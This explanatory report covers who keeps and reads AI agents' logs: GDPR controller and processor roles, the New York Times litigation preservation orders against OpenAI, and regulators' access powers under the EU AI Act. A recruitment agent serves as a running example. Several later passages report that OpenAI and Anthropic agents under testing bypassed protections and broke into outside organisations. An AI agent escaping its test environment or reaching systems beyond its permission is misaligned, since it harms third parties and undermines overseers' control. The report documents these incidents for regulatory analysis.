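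According to CISA's playbook, the change rolled out from September 2023 to June 2024 for customers with Microsoft's E3 (enterprise) or G3 (government) licences or higher. Microsoft switched on most of the logs automatically, but customers had to activate two themselves. As of January 2025, small-business licences included auditing, but it was off by default, so a small company could have been entitled to logs without having any. Microsoft planned to change this default.

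Microsoft said in a later post that premium customers would still have one year of log retention by default, extendable to ten, as well as broader export and faster automated access. A standard customer that discovered an intrusion after seven months would have logs from the time of the intrusion only if it had already exported them.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that all cloud companies provide a minimum standard of audit logging by default and without extra charge. CISA goes slightly further and asks for high-quality logs at no extra charge and with no "additional configuration". A similar default for AI agents would help small deployers more than a template contract clause that they have no power to impose. But an agent's log can contain whole CVs and conversations, so switching on full logging for everyone would create large new stores of personal data. A safer default would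 record times, tool calls, approvals and identifiers, and let each deployer decide whether to add the full text.

Agent vendors may also face less pressure than Microsoft did. The 2023 breach exposed the email of senior US officials, whereas a missing entry in a recruitment log may harm one applicant who never learns that the entry should have existed. Microsoft made some logs free in 2023, but it still charges by use to audit AI applications from other companies.

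## Deciding who may read the logs: data protection, secrecy and court orders

Data protection law limits who may read a log, even if a contract settles who stores it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lists storing a record and consulting it as separate operations, and a company needs a purpose and a legal ground for each. The UK GDPR is almost identical on these points. So the vendor may hold five CVs because the employer asked it to run the agent, yet have no right to browse them for product ideas.

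### Controllers, processors and changes of role

How freely a company may read a log depends on its role under the GDPR. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's documented instructions. These roles do not match those in the AI Act. The employer is a controller because it decided to hire someone and to use an agent for the task. The vendor is usually the employer's processor, and the model provider is usually a further processor engaged by the vendor.

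A company's role can change from one use of the same log to the next, because the GDPR treats a processor that sets its own purposes as a controller for that use.

| Use of the log | Likely role | Effect on reading |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor opens entries to fix a fault that the employer reported. | Processor | The vendor may read what the employer's instructions cover. |
| The vendor keeps a copy to meet its own duty under Article 19 of the AI Act. | Probably controller of that copy | The vendor may use the copy for that duty, but not for unrelated product development. |
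| The model provider checks prompts against its own usage rules. | Disputed, but often controller | The provider needs its own legal ground. |
| The model provider trains a model on the prompts. | Controller | The provider needs its own legal ground and must justify the new purpose. |
| A manager at the employer reads the log to assess the recruiter. | The employer is the controller. | The employer must justify this use separately from hiring. |

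Abuse detection is the hardest of these to classify. The model provider writes the usage rules, chooses the classifier, decides how long to keep flagged content and may close the account, which all look like a controller's decisions. The provider can argue that it is only carrying out instructions, because every customer needs a secure service and accepted the monitoring in the contract. Anthropic's documentation uses the word "processor" for whichever company handles the data, but a label in a contract does not make a company a processor if it decides what happens to the data.

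The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commission's Office (ICO), has made the provider's argument harder to defend. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO has seen developers claim to be controllers only for initial development, maintenance and security, with other companies as controllers for everything downstream. The ICO replied that organisations should interpret the concept of a controller broadly, and that decisions about protocols, permissions and access controls may indicate that a company is deciding how to process data. If the recruitment vendor decides in advance which personnel folders its agent can open, it may therefore be a controller for more than its contract suggests.

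If the model provider is a controller for abuse detection, a rejected applicant can ask it directly for a copy of their data. The provider may struggle to answer, because it keeps its records under the vendor's account and would have to search the prompts for the applicant's name. The employer should state in its privacy notice which companies read the log for their own purposes, since applicants are unlikely to guess.

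Training a model on the log is easier to classify, because it serves the model provider's own business. Legal 500 reports the ICO's view that neither a contract with the user nor the user's instruction to an agent provides a legal ground for all the processing that may follow. A vendor that wants to train on applicants' CVs therefore cannot rely on its terms of service alone. A company may be able to rely on its legitimate interests to train the model that coordinates an agent, but only after a documented assessment. The ICO also doubts that purely internal, commercial product development would qualify for the more generous rules on scientific research.

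### Storage limitation and the AI Act's minimum

The GDPR's storage limitation principle lets a company keep data that identifies people only for as long as is necessary for the purpose of processing it. The AI Act, by contrast, requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. As datenschutz notizen observes, "necessary" is hard to quantify, and a statutory minimum gives a company a reason it can cite for its retention schedule.

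Articles 19 and 26(6) of the Act require logs to be kept for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise, while the GDPR permits storage that another EU law requires. If the GDPR's general principle of storage limitation could override the six-month minimum, the minimum would rarely apply, because most agent logs contain personal data. The better reading is that only a more specific rule, such as a national law that sets a fixed period for applicants' data, can shorten the six months. But the wording of the Act does not exclude the other reading.

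On the better reading, companies will rarely face a direct conflict during the first six months. They have more to justify in other situations:

- After six months, the employer needs another reason to keep the log, such as the time limit for discrimination claims.
- If the agent is not high-risk, the Act sets no minimum, so the employer must justify the whole period. The same is true of high-risk agents until the logging duties begin in December 2027 or later.
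- In the UK, the AI Act does not apply, so a British employer with no EU connection cannot cite the minimum at all.

The minimum also does not justify logging everything, because the GDPR separately requires companies to limit data to what is necessary for their purpose. If the recruitment agent copies all five CVs into the log at every model call, the vendor has to explain why logging each CV once and referring to that copy would not have been enough.

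Suppose that in the second month a rejected applicant asks the vendor to erase their log entries. The GDPR lets a company refuse if EU or member-state law requires it to keep the data, or if someone needs the data for a legal claim. California's four-year rule is neither EU nor member-state law, so it would not justify refusing an applicant in Munich.

### Limiting what each reader sees

A company can reduce the conflict by keeping less identifying detail or by letting fewer people see it, but each of the usual ways of doing this makes an investigation harder.

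| Measure | How it protects people | What it costs an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | The company keeps prompts and outputs apart from times, tool calls and approvals, and deletes the text sooner. | The investigator has to join the stores, and may find that the text has expired. |
| Pseudonyms | Ordinary readers see "applicant 3" instead of a name. | The investigator needs the key that links pseudonyms to people. |
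| Hashes in place of text | The log contains only a fingerprint of each text. | The investigator can check a copy that someone else supplies, but cannot recover the original. |
| Role-based access | Only people with certain jobs can open certain records. | The investigator may wait for permission or miss related entries outside the role. |

Storing the text an agent reads separately from the record of its actions usually loses the least evidence, because the employer can delete the CVs and still establish when the agent acted and who approved the action. But the two stores need a shared identifier so that their records can be matched. If the vendor deletes the text after six months and an applicant complains in the eighth month, the employer could prove that the agent ranked five people but not what it read about them.

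Pseudonyms protect people less than they appear to. A CV that lists two employers and a university can identify its author without a name, and the GDPR still treats the data as personal for a company that can obtain the key linking pseudonyms to people. Pseudonyms can also hide the pattern that an investigator is looking for. Datenschutz notizen gives the example of a hiring system that begins to reject candidates from a particular area. If the company had removed addresses from the log, nobody could detect this pattern from the log alone. The company could instead replace each address with a region and keep the precise address in a store that only an investigator can open.

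The key to the pseudonyms matters for accountability as well as privacy. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that every consequential action should be traceable to a human and to what that human delegated. If the employer loses the key, it cannot show that the person who approved an invitation had authority to do so.

Hashes suit long documents better than short fields. If a field can contain only "invite" or "reject", anyone can hash both words and see which hash matches. The company can prevent this by mixing a secret value into the hash, but the investigator then depends on whoever holds the secret. The original text also can't be recovered from a hash, so the company must make sure that one party keeps the text.

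Surapani and colleagues describe two ways of controlling what an agent may do, and both can also control who reads its logs. Role-based control grants permissions by job, while under attribute-based control they also depend on the record, the action and the circumstances. A role-based rule might let every member of the employer's legal team open every hiring log. An attribute-based rule could admit only the lawyer handling a complaint, only to entries for that vacancy and only until the complaint closes. The attribute-based rule takes more work to set up, and an investigator who discovers a link to another vacancy would have to request access again.

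Some software also needs permission to read the logs. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI the ICOs early thoughts on the data protection implications* (2026) reports the ICO's suggestion that organisations may need a standalone system to monitor agent logs, interpret them and intervene. Such a system might have to read every entry, which could give it more access to the logs than anyone in the company. The company should log what the monitoring system opens and limit which of its alerts include the underlying text.

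### The UK regulator's call for evidence

On 8 October 2026, the ICO published a call for evidence on AI agents, covering security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and the lawful use of data. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, notes that the document is not binding, but the responses will inform a statutory code that the ICO takes into account when it enforces the law.

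According to Legal 500, the ICO expects organisations to be able to reconstruct what happened if an agent behaves unexpectedly, and presents logging as one way to do this. It also wants them to have a clear way to tell when an agent is operating, and suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. The recruitment agent's log would then identify both the agent and the person or team responsible for it.

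The document is less definite about how to do this. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30 requests for evidence across the six themes. The requests cover structured logging that records the agent's identity alongside its actions, tamper-evident records, and audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data. The ICO also asks what developers should tell deployers so that they can set out controller and processor roles. According to TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026), the ICO asks under the accountability theme how organisations track agents' actions in practice.

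These requests can conflict. An audit trail that shows a recruiter whose data the agent used also shows the recruiter other people's data. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026) gives the example of an agent that opens a user's contacts to send invitations. The user needs to know which contacts the agent used, but a full record could reveal more about those people than the task required. The ICO has not set a retention period for agent logs or specified who should hold them, so British companies must work this out from the general principles for now.

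Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, wrote on 24 November that guidance is due in spring 2027. The ICO also co-sponsored a resolution on privacy-protective agentic AI, which the Global Privacy Assembly adopted that week. The Assembly's members include EU data protection authorities, but its resolutions do not bind companies. A deployer in the EU still has to derive its rules for agent logs mainly from the GDPR.

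The ICO confirmed in October that it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent agent testing and deployment. It wants to know what risk assessments and safeguards were in place when agents reportedly bypassed protections and accessed outside systems such as Hugging Face.

### How a lawsuit overrode OpenAI's deletion promises

A court can override a company's deletion schedule and its promise that nobody outside the company will read its logs. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, and wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. Most of these logs record chatbot conversations rather than agents' actions, but OpenAI also stores records for agents that call its models.

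Law360's *OpenAI* reports that in January 2025 the court refused to order OpenAI to preserve all the logs. It instead asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the data of users who wanted their chats deleted. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output log data it would otherwise delete. The order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order* (2025), notes that OpenAI's latest responses did not state whether it had taken, or would take, such steps.

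Loeb & Loeb's *Court orders OpenAI to retain all output log data* explains that the order applied even where OpenAI had committed to delete the data. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out that the order also covered paying customers' API outputs, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. If an employer's recruitment agent used that API, OpenAI could have had to store applicants' data for months because of a lawsuit that did not involve the employer.

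OpenAI (2025) asked Wang the next day to reconsider, because the order required it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to its users. Wang (2025) refused in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.16.25 Order*, but left OpenAI free to renew the request. On 3 June, OpenAI filed a formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025), arguing that no evidence justified such a sweeping order.

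District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. That inference would be weaker for a business whose agent logs expire on a fixed schedule, since they are deleted regardless of what they contain. In October 2025, the court ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new data on this scale, but the logs OpenAI had already set aside remained available for the lawsuit.

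The preservation order required OpenAI to keep the logs but did not let the publishers read them. A separate order on 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the random sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and did not affect API customers or users of the Enterprise, Edu and Business versions. The preservation order could therefore cover API customers' data even though this disclosure did not.

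OpenAI objected, and its security chief warned that the release would ignore longstanding privacy standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*. OpenAI also proposed that it search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. This would have exposed far fewer users, but it would have let the defendant run the search for evidence. Conversations without copying also matter, because the publishers need them to estimate how often copying occurs.

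Wang refused to reconsider in early December. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she rejected the privacy objection because OpenAI had not shown how users were at risk when the logs were de-identified and a protective order restricted how the parties could use the evidence. Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents.

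This answer would protect people less well in a dispute over agent logs, because a reader may still recognise the applicant from their career after software has removed names and email addresses from a CV. A court that took the same approach to the recruitment log would need stricter limits on who may open it, or a much smaller sample.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). That summer, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs and concealing its search tools, Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. On 14 August, OpenAI denied violating a preservation order. Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions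 Bid In News Copyright MDL*, adds that the proposed sanctions could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, so OpenAI may now want to use the sample it resisted disclosing in its defence. On 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a full trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

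A deployer cannot avoid such orders by contract, but it can require the model provider to notify it promptly of any order, where the law allows, and to keep the preserved data separate from data in ordinary use. Zero data retention probably gives more protection than a promise to delete after 30 days, because there is normally no stored text to preserve. But a court can still order the deployer to preserve and produce its own log.

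### Trade secrets in prompts and reasoning text

Vendors and model providers also refuse access to protect their own secrets. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A system prompt can meet this test if the vendor spent months refining it and does not show it to customers. The vendor's claim is weaker if users can get the agent to repeat the prompt in a chat.

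Deciding who may read reasoning text is more difficult. A model provider can argue for secrecy on the ground that competitors would use the text to train their own models, and the text may also quote the vendor's system prompt. But a passage that compares two applicants contains personal data about both and may reveal the employer's hiring plans, so the applicants and the employer also have an interest in who reads it.

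When a company relies on trade secrets to withhold information about an automated decision, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person affected may see. The EU's Court of Justice held this in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, where a person had asked how the company reached its decision in an automated credit check.

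It is often enough for the vendor to black out the parts of the system prompt that deal with other functions and leave the hiring instructions, the version number and the date of the last change. But the vendor could also black out passages that would embarrass it. If the prompt told the agent to favour applicants who could start at once, for example, the redacted copy could omit the cause of the rejection. Someone other than the vendor should therefore compare the redacted text with the original, at least when the two sides disagree about the redactions.

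Alternatively, a reader can inspect the full text on a supervised computer without being able to copy it. This protects the secret better than handing over a file, and the reader can check the context of each passage. It is also slow, and the reader cannot run their own analysis unless the vendor allows the necessary software. The vendor should not be able to monitor the reader's searches, because those searches could reveal the other side's case.

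For most complaints, a redacted copy with controlled inspection of the disputed passages would be proportionate. An employer can pay a lawyer or technical expert to inspect them, but a rejected applicant usually can't afford to and may have to rely on an authority to read the text for them.

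## Answering a regulator's request for logs

A company asked for an agent's logs should check which authority is asking and which article the request cites. These details determine whether the company has to answer, what it has to hand over and which fine it risks. The table lists the main routes for such requests under the AI Act once the high-risk duties apply.

| Who asks | Who receives the request | Provision | What the authority can obtain |
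|---|---|---|---|
| National authority | System provider | Article 21 | Proof of compliance, and logs under the provider's control |
| National authority | Deployer | Articles 26(12) and 74 | Cooperation, and data needed to check compliance |
| National authority | System provider | Article 74 | Documentation and development data, and later source code |
| Fundamental-rights body | Market surveillance authority, which may ask the provider or deployer | Article 77 | Information and documentation created or kept under the Act |
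| AI Office | Provider of a system it supervises, and deployers in the same group | Articles 75 and 75a | Information, inspections, explanations and retention of data |
| AI Office | Model provider | Articles 91 and 92 | Documentation, further information and access to the model |

### Logs held by the provider and the deployer

Suppose a national authority suspects that the recruitment agent ranks older applicants lower. Under Article 21, it can send the vendor a reasoned request that explains the suspicion and asks for every ranking for three vacancies. The vendor must supply the documents that demonstrate the agent's compliance, in a language the authority can easily understand. Under Article 21(2), the vendor must also give the authority access to any automatically generated logs that it controls.

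The article sets no deadline or format for the logs, so the authority should set a date and ask for an export with a description of each field. Read-only access to a dashboard might satisfy the wording, but it would make hundreds of rankings hard to compare. A vendor based outside the EU must empower its authorised representative in the EU to provide the same access.

The rule for deployers is vaguer. Article 26(12) requires them to cooperate with any action an authority takes over a high-risk system, but does not mention logs. An employer would be unwise to assume that only the vendor has to hand over logs, because Article 74 also gives authorities their powers under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, (EU) 2019/1020, and extends those powers to deployers. The authority can require data on compliance in any format, wherever the company stores it. The employer could object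 that the AI Act mentions log access only for providers, but the authority could hardly enforce the deployer's duty to keep logs without a right to see them.

### Source code, secrets and what the recipient may withhold

Article 74 also gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. It can ask for source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance, and only after tests and checks based on the other material have not settled the matter. In the recruitment case, the rule that cut off the last page of a CV would be in the vendor's source code. The authority would have to start with the logs and documentation, and could ask for the code only if it could not find the cause of the missing page there.

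The system prompt is harder to classify. The software sends it to the model with each call, so a log of complete model inputs contains it. The vendor would therefore have to produce the prompt with the log, even if it called the prompt source code and asked the authority to wait.

A vendor can seldom refuse to hand over a log because it is confidential, though it can usually expect the authority to protect it. For example, it cannot withhold the rankings just because they would be useful to competitors. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and personal data, to request only what is strictly necessary, to secure what they receive and to delete it when they no longer need it. A vendor can therefore ask the authority to narrow its request, for example to three vacancies instead of a year of hiring. It can also offer to replace names with pseudonyms and keep the key until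 the authority needs a name.

A company may also worry about incriminating itself. In competition cases, the EU's courts have let companies refuse to give answers that would amount to admitting an infringement, but not refuse to hand over documents that already exist. If the courts apply the same distinction to the AI Act, a vendor could decline to explain why it broke a rule but would still have to produce the log.

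### Requests from fundamental-rights bodies

An equality body may want the recruitment log to investigate discrimination. The original Article 77 allowed it to request documentation directly from companies. Under the amended article, the request goes through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer where necessary and without undue delay. The European Parliament and Council also extended the right from documentation to "any information or documentation", which makes it easier to argue that logs are included.

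This indirect route gives companies a single point of contact, but the extra step takes time, and logs may be deleted in the meantime. If another law lets the equality body question the employer directly, it can still do so under the amendment, and it should do so early if the log has a short retention period.

### Which authority supervises the agent

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus, makes the AI Office solely responsible for two groups of systems. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model, where the same company, or companies in the same undertaking, developed both the model and the system. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes these companies as the same corporate group. The second group is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

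In the group of systems with a common developer, national authorities keep:

- AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices
- AI used in critical infrastructure
- systems provided by law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions, where Article 74(6) applies
- systems used in the administration of justice

Hiring is not an exception. The recruitment agent's supervisor therefore depends on who made the model.

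| Arrangement | Supervisor of the system provider | Supervisor of the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| An independent vendor builds the agent on another company's model. | National authority | National authority |
| A model provider sells its own recruitment agent to an outside employer. | AI Office | National authority |
| A model provider uses its own agent to hire its own staff. | AI Office | AI Office |
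| An outside employer uses an agent built into a very large online platform. | AI Office | National authority |
| A bank scores loan applicants with an agent built on its own model. | Usually the national financial supervisor | Usually the national financial supervisor |

In every arrangement, the AI Office also supervises the model provider's separate duties for a general-purpose model. Even an investigation of an independent vendor's agent can therefore involve two authorities if investigators need a record that only the model provider holds.

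The division becomes awkward when a model provider sells its own agent. Suppose an employer in Munich uses one, and an applicant is invited by mistake. The AI Office can obtain the provider's log of prompts, rankings and tool calls. The German authority supervises the employer, whose messaging system holds the recruiter's original request and approval. Each authority can obtain only part of the record, which may not be enough to show whether the recruiter approved the wrong person or the agent changed the name afterwards.

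The split is defensible because the AI Office already examines these companies' models, and 27 national authorities would otherwise have to build the same expertise. National authorities, in turn, are closer to the many employers, schools and lenders that use the agents. But the employer's record and the provider's record concern the same event, so the split works only if the authorities can exchange these records.

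### What the AI Office can demand

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can ask for information by simple request or by decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, the information must be correct and not misleading. The company must answer a decision, though it can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice. In both cases, the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants and set a deadline.

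A company that ignores a decision risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. The maximum fine for misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts in each case.

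During an inspection, officials can enter business premises in the Union, examine and copy data on any medium, question staff and seal records. If national law requires a court's permission, the judge checks whether the inspection would be arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether the investigation is necessary. Officials have no power to enter a data centre in the United States. The AI Office can also inspect remotely, but this may be of little use if the company refuses to provide a login.

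The most useful power for logs is in Article 75a(6), which lets the AI Office order a company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. Without such an order, a log could expire while officials were still preparing their questions. The article doesn't require a formal investigation, so the AI Office could issue the order before opening one.

This power covers only companies under the AI Office's supervision. In the Munich case, the AI Office could order the provider to keep its log but would need the German authority's help to preserve the employer's. The general market surveillance rules do not include retention orders in the minimum powers of national authorities, although national law may add them. The employer should therefore suspend deletion itself as soon as it learns of the investigation.

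### Whether the authorities must share logs

The Act requires authorities to cooperate, but their duties run more strongly towards the AI Office than away from it.

| From | To | Duty | Whether it covers logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authorities | AI Office | Cooperate actively and give necessary assistance | Probably, because the wording is broad |
| AI Office | National authority where the company or its representative is based | Send a copy of the information request | No, only the questions |
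| AI Office | National authority that asked it to act | Reply within four months and report major developments if it acts | No, because updates exclude confidential information |
| AI Office | Relevant national authorities | Share information from monitoring with outside experts or national teams | Possibly |
| AI Office | National authority that cannot get information about a model | Supply relevant information within 30 days | Possibly, if the log counts as information about the model |

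The AI Office can also ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf. For example, the German authority could request the Munich employer's messages and pass them on. The German authority's right to the provider's log is less clear. If the provider's EU representative is in Ireland, even the copy of the AI Office's request goes to the Irish authority instead.

A four-month wait for a reply is too long when records are kept only briefly. Suppose the applicant complains in the second month after the decision, and the German authority refers the matter to the AI Office in the third. The AI Office could take until the seventh month to say whether it will act, and by then the six-month minimum for keeping the log will have passed. The German authority should therefore use its first letter to request an immediate retention order and to list the times and identifiers that link the employer's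 messages to the provider's log.

Sharing also lets more people read the record. If the AI Office moves towards a decision against the provider, the provider may see the AI Office's file under negotiated terms that protect business secrets. The provider could then ask for the employer's messages. An employer should mark its secrets and the applicants' personal data when it gives logs to an authority, since it may not have a later chance to do so.

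Article 75a(8) also bars the AI Office from using what it collects for purposes other than those of the AI Act. The Office could argue that helping an equality body under Article 77 is one of those purposes. But if the equality body then used the log to enforce discrimination law, the provider could object that this was a different purpose. Article 75a does not resolve the point.

### Requests to model providers

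When the recruitment vendor buys its model from another company, the national authority cannot enforce the model provider's duties under Chapter V. If the authority has made every appropriate effort to obtain information about the model and still cannot finish its investigation, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access to that information under Article 75(3). The model provider might object that one customer's prompts are information about that customer's agent, not about the model. The authority would have a better case for requesting reasoning text that explains the model's behaviour and that the vendor never received.

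According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the AI Office can also request a model provider's documentation for its own purposes, and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through an API or to source code. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reports that detailed rules on technical access, independent experts and confidentiality entered into force on 10 August 2026. The European Commission requires model providers to submit documents through EU SEND, a secure platform.

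An evaluation cannot replace a missing log. Experts could give the model the same five CVs and see which candidate it prefers, but this would not show what it wrote on the day in question, and the model may have changed since. Articles 91 and 92 do not mention preserving records, so a model provider that receives a request should stop automatic deletion of the relevant records on its own initiative.

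The AI Office can send requests that look alike but differ in legal force. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls information requests "legally binding", but also explains that a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system. Under Article 91, a model provider must supply the information and can be fined if it does not. A company such as OpenAI, which offers both models and agents, could receive both kinds of request.

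### The first requests in 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. Until then, it depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access.

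The Commission used these powers before the end of the month. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered model security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content or joined informal talks about compliance. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that the Commission was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely only on the companies' statements.

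The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, connects the requests to the summer's incidents, in which the companies' agents broke into outside organisations. The two companies had disclosed documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

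Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The agents were being tested, and the Act excludes testing before a model or system reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during the test phase but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

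That answer does not fit the text easily, because the exclusion depends on whether the model is on the market, not on where its effects appear. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as tests of a system for its intended purpose, which does not easily describe an escape. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* points out. A provider could still reply that this duty begins only when the particular model goes on sale. If the provider is right, Article 91 may give the AI Office no basis for demanding the test logs.

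KultureGeek reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each received two requests and replied on 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones had affected European companies and how the two providers had changed their risk assessments. None of these press accounts mentions a demand for the agents' activity logs. The providers would probably need their logs to identify the affected organisations, but they could give the AI Office their conclusions without handing over the logs.

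In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Powers that apply before the duty to keep logs

Authorities can already ask for some records that nobody yet has to keep. Digital Policy Alert dates the start of the AI Office's new enforcement powers to 2 August 2026, and the general powers in Article 74 also apply. But the duties to generate and keep high-risk logs start in December 2027 for systems such as the recruitment agent. The specific right of access to logs in Article 21 starts on the same day.

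Until then, an authority must tie its request to a duty that already applies. For example, the Act has banned most systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace since February 2025. If an authority suspected that the recruitment agent did this in video interviews, it could use its general powers to ask the vendor for data. It could probably obtain any logs the vendor still had, but the vendor would not have broken the Act's retention rules if it had deleted them after 30 days under its ordinary schedule.

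The AI Office can partly close this gap for the systems it supervises by ordering a company to retain data from the date of the order, but this cannot recover data the company has already deleted. The order must also help assess compliance with a duty under the Act, so the AI Office would struggle to justify one based only on high-risk rules that do not yet apply. Some national authorities have a more basic problem because their own establishment has been delayed, which the Omnibus gives as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

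### When the log contains too little

Even after December 2027, the right of access will be only as useful as the log's contents. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* objects that the provider largely decides how detailed the log is.

Article 12 leaves the detail open, and the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies does not fill it in. The request's passage on logging has 32 words, names no log fields and asks for specifications that cover everything in Article 12. The paper calls this circular, because the law relies on the standard for the contents of a log, and the request for the standard refers back to the law.

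That criticism applies to the request, but not necessarily to the standard. The draft logging standard was open for public enquiry until 20 August 2026, and it can be more specific than the Commission's request. The paper acknowledges that it was written without access to the draft, because drafts at that stage are not public. Even a detailed standard would be voluntary, so a vendor could comply with Article 12 in another way, but it would then have to show that its own log serves the article's purposes.

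That burden gives authorities more influence than the objection suggests. Article 21(1) requires the vendor to provide the information that demonstrates compliance. If the log records too little to reveal risks or support monitoring, the authority can find that the agent breaches Article 12 and require the vendor to correct it. The correction would improve later logs, but the rejected applicant whose case prompted the request would still have no explanation.

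*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* proposes levels of traceability that an authority could use to judge a log. At the first level above current requirements, the log records each step's type, its position in the sequence and which step's output it used. According to the paper, most existing monitoring tools could support this. An investigator could then follow the recruitment agent from a CV to a ranking to an invitation. The next level adds the data needed for a replay, which no provision of the Act requires.

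Until a standard settles the matter, an authority would do well to ask for the vendor's list of log fields before asking for any entries. The list contains no applicants' data, so the vendor has little reason to withhold it. If the list has no field for approvals or tool results, the authority will know it also needs the employer's and the calendar company's records, and can request them before they expire.

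## Giving auditors and incident investigators access

Authorities can order a company to hand over an agent's logs, but auditors and private investigators usually need the company's consent, a contract or a specific law. How much they need to see depends on what they want to find out. An auditor might check that a recruiter approves every invitation, while an investigator reconstructs a particular incident, such as the recruitment agent inviting the wrong applicant. An outsider harmed by an agent may not know whose agent it was, and would have to find out before asking anyone for its logs.

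| Reader | What they need | Who can grant access |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The criteria, a list of log fields and a fair selection of entries | The audited company, sometimes because a contract or law requires it |
| Investigator | Every record of the incident from each company involved, with identifiers that match | Each company that holds a record, or an authority or court that can compel them |
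| Injured outsider | The identity of the agent's operator, and then a hold on its log | The model provider, usually at the request of the police, a court or an online platform |

An auditor can often work with a few hundred entries from a whole year. That sample would probably be useless to an investigator, who needs all the records from one afternoon, including the types that Ezell and colleagues list. Audit rights in a contract therefore don't guarantee that an investigator will get the records they need.

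### How much of the log an auditor sees

| Access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| A summary by the company | What the company claims, and whether its claims are consistent with each other | Whether the log supports the claims |
| A sample chosen by the company | That the log has the required fields, and that the control worked in some cases | How often the control failed, because the company can leave out the failures |
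| A sample chosen by the auditor | Roughly how often the control failed | Whether rare failures occurred |
| Direct search of the log | Every recorded failure that the search can recognise | Actions that the agent's software never logged, or that someone deleted |

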